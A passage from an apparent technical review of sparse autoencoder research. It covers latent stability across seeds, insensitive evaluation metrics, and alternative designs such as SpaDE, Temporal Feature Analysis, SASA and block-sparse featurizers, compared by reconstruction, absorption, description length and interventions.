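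The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases. Stability also depended on the method. With an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of latents were unstable at an L0 of 62, but explained variance was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for TopK at an L0 of 64.

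Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same subspace. The directions of these latents filled a smaller part of the space than those of stable latents, and that part was similar from seed to seed. The similarity is better evidence than the difference in size, some of which may arise because there were about a fifth as many unstable latents as stable ones, and a smaller set of vectors fills a space less evenly.

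They also showed that this can happen with sparse data. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 features, 80 with directions spread through the whole space and 20 with directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs kept finding the plane. Curved features that an SAE covers with many latents would give the same result, and the GPT-2 experiments cannot distinguish them from separate features that share a plane.

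Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though the latents could still score highly on interpretability. So something GPT-2 learned constrains the dictionary.

This result fits poorly with the idea that random networks pass on a sparse code from the text, because SAEs should then agree on the code's directions. Activations in a random network may contain few features, which would explain the disagreement if SAEs forced to activate 64 latents on each token chose the extra ones arbitrarily.

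### Are the metrics to blame?

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. If the metrics are insensitive, a trained SAE could be much better than a frozen one and still get the same score.

There is good evidence that reconstruction and probing scores are insensitive to changes in an SAE's dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the scores were often close to those of the large runs. However, when a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B was trained on 5 million tokens, only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the large run. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

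A dominant first principal component (PC1) can make explained variance look good in vision models, as it did in language models. When Delisle and Tan used 50 neurons to remove the extreme activations from a vision model, the overall fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.013 to 0.415, but the FVU outside PC1 rose only from 0.343 to 0.429.

Chanin measured the noise in standard SAE benchmarks by evaluating the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different seeds. Probing scores varied enough that a gap below about 0.035 between two single runs is unreliable. The gap between full training and the best frozen decoder is only 0.03, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which makes smaller gaps detectable. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between scores of 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real.

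Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench features, where the true quality of each SAE is known. Probing scores generally rose with the similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones. But when the probe could use 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with accuracy above 0.99, while the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with similarly high probing scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they recover the true directions. The interpretability and editing tests need real language, so nobody can validate them this way.

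Two other benchmarks, which remove the latents associated with one concept and check whether this affects only that concept, did much worse. Their scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and one of them ranked an SAE with the exact true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used neither benchmark, so these failures do not explain the ties they found.

Insensitive metrics weaken the case for SAEs as much as the case against them, because interpretable latents and successful edits were the main early evidence for sparse linear structure. Chanin did not repeat the comparisons of frozen and fully trained SAEs. The most reliable probing test in the audit uses 113 data sets instead of five and can resolve differences of about 0.004 between single runs when the probe uses one latent. Running it on both kinds of SAE would show whether learned directions add as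 little as the smaller test suggests.

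## Autoencoders built on other assumptions

An ordinary SAE's scores are weak evidence about how activations are structured. Researchers can learn more by changing one of the SAE's assumptions. If, with the same resources, the new version recovers known structure better or predicts more about the language model, the old assumption probably fit the data poorly.

### Where a latent can be active

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions built into each activation function. The activation function replaces the encoder's list of linear readings, one per latent, with the nearest list in some allowed set. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers, and TopK also requires that at most *k* entries be nonzero. If the readings are (2, 1, −1), ReLU returns (2, 1, 0) and TopK with *k* = 1 returns (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a similar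 step that switches each latent on or off.

The allowed set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever a linear function of the activation exceeds a threshold, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. So it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates activations that contain the concept from those that don't. Three clusters at 1, 2 and 3 on a line don't meet this condition, because no single threshold isolates the middle one.

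TopK keeps the *k* latents with the largest readings, so, biases aside, lengthening an activation doesn't change which ones it keeps. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because it always uses *k* latents, Hindupur and colleagues conclude that it also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. This follows if each activation contains one concept, as in their experiments. If an activation is a sparse sum of several concepts, a six-dimensional concept could use more of the *k* latents on a token and the other concepts fewer.

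Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument to the result of Locatello and colleagues that a method's inductive biases must match the structure of the data. But that theorem is about models that researchers cannot distinguish with any data, whereas Hindupur and colleagues describe solutions that a given encoder cannot represent, a failure that researchers can detect on data with known structure.

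### Prototypes instead of directions

To relax both assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent has a prototype, a point *w*<sub>i</sub> in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|^2$$

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input. For example, if *λ* is 1 and three prototypes are at squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 2, it subtracts each squared distance from 0.9 and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Only nearby prototypes are active, and their number can vary between inputs.

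The first test used clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did fairly poorly on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

TopK's result may be partly a failure of training. With *k* = 1 and a bias of −½‖*w*‖², a TopK latent's reading is

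$$w^\top x - \tfrac12\|w\|^2 = \tfrac12\big(\|x\|^2 - \|x - w\|^2\big)$$

The largest reading then belongs to the nearest *w*, so a TopK encoder with biases can also select by distance.

The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters. At one setting, SpaDE used almost exactly as many latents as each cluster had dimensions.

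Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs on a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial grammar and on DINOv2, a vision model. SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly in the transformer. In DINOv2, they identified ten classes of image better than the other SAEs' latents did.

These results show that an SAE's assumptions can determine what it finds. They are weaker evidence about language models, because none of the networks was a pretrained language model and no two concepts occurred together. If feature A has its prototype at *f*<sub>A</sub> and feature B at *f*<sub>B</sub>, any weighted average of the two lies between them, but a token that contains both features lies at *f*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>B</sub>. SpaDE therefore assumes that activations form clusters, instead of assuming that they are sums of features. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example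 of how to build data properties into an SAE, and do not claim that it is the best design.

### Dependence between tokens

SAEs also assume that the tokens of a text are independent. Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption on activations from two pretrained language models. The space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens captured up to 80% of an activation's variance. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space capture 22% of the variance of noise that is equally strong in every direction. But the similarity between activations also depended on their positions in the text, unlike in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position.

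They also estimated how many independent directions the activations vary in at each position, and found that this number rose steadily through the text. If this reflects a growing number of active features, a fixed *k* will be too large for early tokens or too small for later ones. This fits the observation that SAEs reconstruct the first 200 tokens of a text more easily than later ones.

Dependence between tokens does not by itself contradict sparsity. A feature for a paragraph's topic could be active on every token of that paragraph, which would violate the assumption of independence, and still be rare in the training data as a whole.

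#### Separating the predictable part

Lubana and colleagues' replacement, called Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the code for each token *t* into a predictable part *z*<sub>p</sub> and a novel part *z*<sub>n</sub>:

$$\hat x_t = D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}), \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D\, z_{p,t})\big)$$

An attention module computes the predictable part as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, choosing the weights by comparing those tokens with the current activation. The novel part is an ordinary SAE code, with TopK or BatchTopK as *σ*, for what the predictable part doesn't capture. The sparsity constraint and the prior that treats tokens as independent apply only to the novel part.

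They trained this model and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well. The temporal model explained 73–79% of the variance on stories, web text and code, compared with 72–79% for the BatchTopK SAE and 29–40% for a model with only the predictable part.

The gain was in the kind of information the codes contain. Lubana and colleagues split each sequence of activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half. They then measured how well each code preserved the pattern of similarities between tokens in each half, on a scale from 0 to 1:

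| Code | Slowly changing half | Quickly changing half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In 50 synthetic stories, two tokens had much more similar predictable codes if they belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event, and clustering them mostly grouped repeated words. In conversations, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's more clearly than the SAE codes did.

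Some of this advantage is built in, because an average over earlier tokens must change slowly. A running average of the activations would probably do well on some of the same tests. A more informative experiment used random walks on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words. Gemma had to infer from the sequence which words were neighbours. Replacing the last token's representation with the predictable code for another node shifted Gemma's predictions to that node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes. The same replacement with SAE codes or the novel code worked for none of the nine.

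#### What the temporal model costs

The predictable part is dense, with no limit on how many latents it uses. When Lubana and colleagues reconstructed activations from each part alone, the sparse, novel part explained about 65% of the variance and the predictable part 11–17%.

Training was also less reliable. The two parts compete to reconstruct the activation, and in some runs the novel part dominated and left the predictable part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama models until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may have the right bias for deep layers but not for earlier ones.

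They found that the usual automated methods can label the novel latents, and showed examples for optimism, manipulation and slang. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the novel latents scored lower on automated interpretability than its SAE's latents on both language models it tested. That SAE has a single sparse code and learns a separate timescale for each latent. Latents with longer learned timescales stayed active over longer stretches of text, which suggests that an SAE can drop the independence assumption without adding a dense code.

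Vision models have a similar problem with neighbouring image patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that an SAE with a prior linking neighbouring patches recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On real vision-model activations, its latents also matched concepts better, but it reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately, mostly losing fine spatial detail.

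### Groups of latents

Ordinary SAEs often spread a curved feature over many latents, as Bhalla and colleagues observed. Researchers can instead divide the latents into small groups and limit how many groups are active at once. The latents in a group then turn on together and can take any values, including negative ones.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) built such an SAE for language models, called SASA. It keeps the groups whose readings have the greatest combined length and penalizes groups for using more dimensions than they need.

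Their case for groups begins with a bound on the number of latents an ordinary SAE needs. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere in *d* dimensions and the SAE can use at most *k* latents on it, with *k* less than *d*. To bring the worst error down to *ε*, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound on the number of latents by 32 if one latent can be active and by 2 if three can. If six can be active, six latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar effect in synthetic data. When they lowered L0 from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647, while for four-dimensional features it stayed near 8.

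#### Results on GPT-2

They compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small. All had 24,576 decoder directions, about 120 active numbers per token and 300 million training tokens. SASA's directions formed 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active. The table shows the best ordinary SAE on each measure:

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
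| Absorption of concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 88.4% | 83.2% |

In absorption, a specific latent stops a more general one from activating. The concept families were sets such as weekdays, countries and animals. A classifier tried to identify the family member from the values of either one SASA group or up to six ordinary latents.

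SASA did better on the measures it was designed to improve and worse on the others. Its reconstructions left 1.3% of the loss unrecovered, more than four times as much as the best ordinary SAE. The two family tests may also favour it. For absorption, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each group as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. For the other test, they chose the ordinary latents that best detected the whole family, which would exclude a latent that responds only to Tuesday. The first-letter test scored single latents in both kinds of SAE, so its result is the strongest evidence for groups here.

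Reducing the group size from six to two raised absorption of concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly the level of the ordinary SAEs. But a larger group can combine several features. One group in the GPT-2 dictionary responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so a group does not necessarily correspond to a single feature either.

#### Recovering known surfaces

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) showed that limiting the number of active groups is the right prior for a sparse sum of low-dimensional surfaces. Their derivation is like the one that turns an L1 penalty into a prior. They call their SAEs block-sparse featurizers. On synthetic data of this kind, a single group explained 93–97% of the variance of its matching feature, compared with about 53% for a single latent in a TopK SAE.

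Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method independently. They embedded 64 line segments and 64 curved surfaces in 128 dimensions, with four present in each sample, and matched the SAE's settings to the data. The table gives the average share of a feature's variance that its best match explained:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
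|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an ordinary SAE's latents after training closed more than half of the gap when the features were independent, so much of the information was already in the ordinary dictionary. The grouping methods did worse when different features tended to occur together, because they rely on which latents fire together.

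Even with ideal settings, the block-sparse featurizer split some features between two groups. The split features varied with the random seed, and every feature had a single group in at least one of ten runs, so training probably causes the splitting. A selection rule that makes overlapping groups compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

All the groups had three dimensions, which is itself an assumption, and some groups absorbed up to three separate one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing groups of one, two and three dimensions, but training never sorted the features into groups of the right size. One selection rule chose the larger groups too often, and another chose the smaller ones too often.

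### Paying for flexibility

A more flexible model can fit data better even if its assumptions are no closer to the truth. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction always improved when they added groups, allowed more groups to be active, or gave each group more dimensions, so reconstruction alone is not enough to rank the designs.

They compared designs by description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The bits pay for the list of active groups, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. An ordinary SAE with the same number of directions has a longer list to transmit. If there are *G* groups of *b* latents and *k* groups are active, the two lists cost

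$$\log_2 \binom{G}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad \log_2 \binom{Gb}{kb}$$

bits. For the sizes that Dalili and Mahdavi used on GPT-2, these are about 179 and 1,089 bits per token. The group code needs about 120 more bits for the signs of its 120 numbers, which leaves a saving of about 790 bits. If the error is spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the group code would remain the shorter one until its squared error was about four times that of the ordinary SAE.

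Fel and colleagues found that groups of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions of activations in the vision model DINOv3, at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Groups allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. This is good evidence for multidimensional features in that model, although the description-length formula somewhat exaggerates the advantage of groups. It treats every set of active latents as equally likely, but a more efficient code for an ordinary SAE would use fewer bits for latents that often fire together.

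The same accounting would be a demanding test of Temporal Feature Analysis. The method computes the predictable part using attention weights that depend on the current activation, so the message would have to include those weights. If the predictable part depended only on earlier tokens, a receiver who already had those tokens could compute it, and it would add no bits to the message.

Interventions are another control, because a design can fit activations better without isolating anything the language model uses. Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on a SASA group for months in Mistral 7B. Erasing the group's subspace reduced the probability of a month as the next word from 86.1% to 40.9%, while erasing control subspaces left it at 84.7% or more. In other prompts, adding the group's direction raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 78.7%, while the controls raised it to at most 8.3%.

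This experiment shows that Mistral uses the group's directions. Because the controls were other groups and random vectors, it doesn't show that groups give better directions than ordinary latents. A fairer test would choose a group and an equal number of ordinary latents using one set of prompts, then compare their effects on different prompts.

Researchers could also train each new design on data that lack the structure it is meant to exploit. They could train the group-based designs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and the temporal model on real activations in shuffled order. Any gain that remained would come from the designs' extra flexibility.
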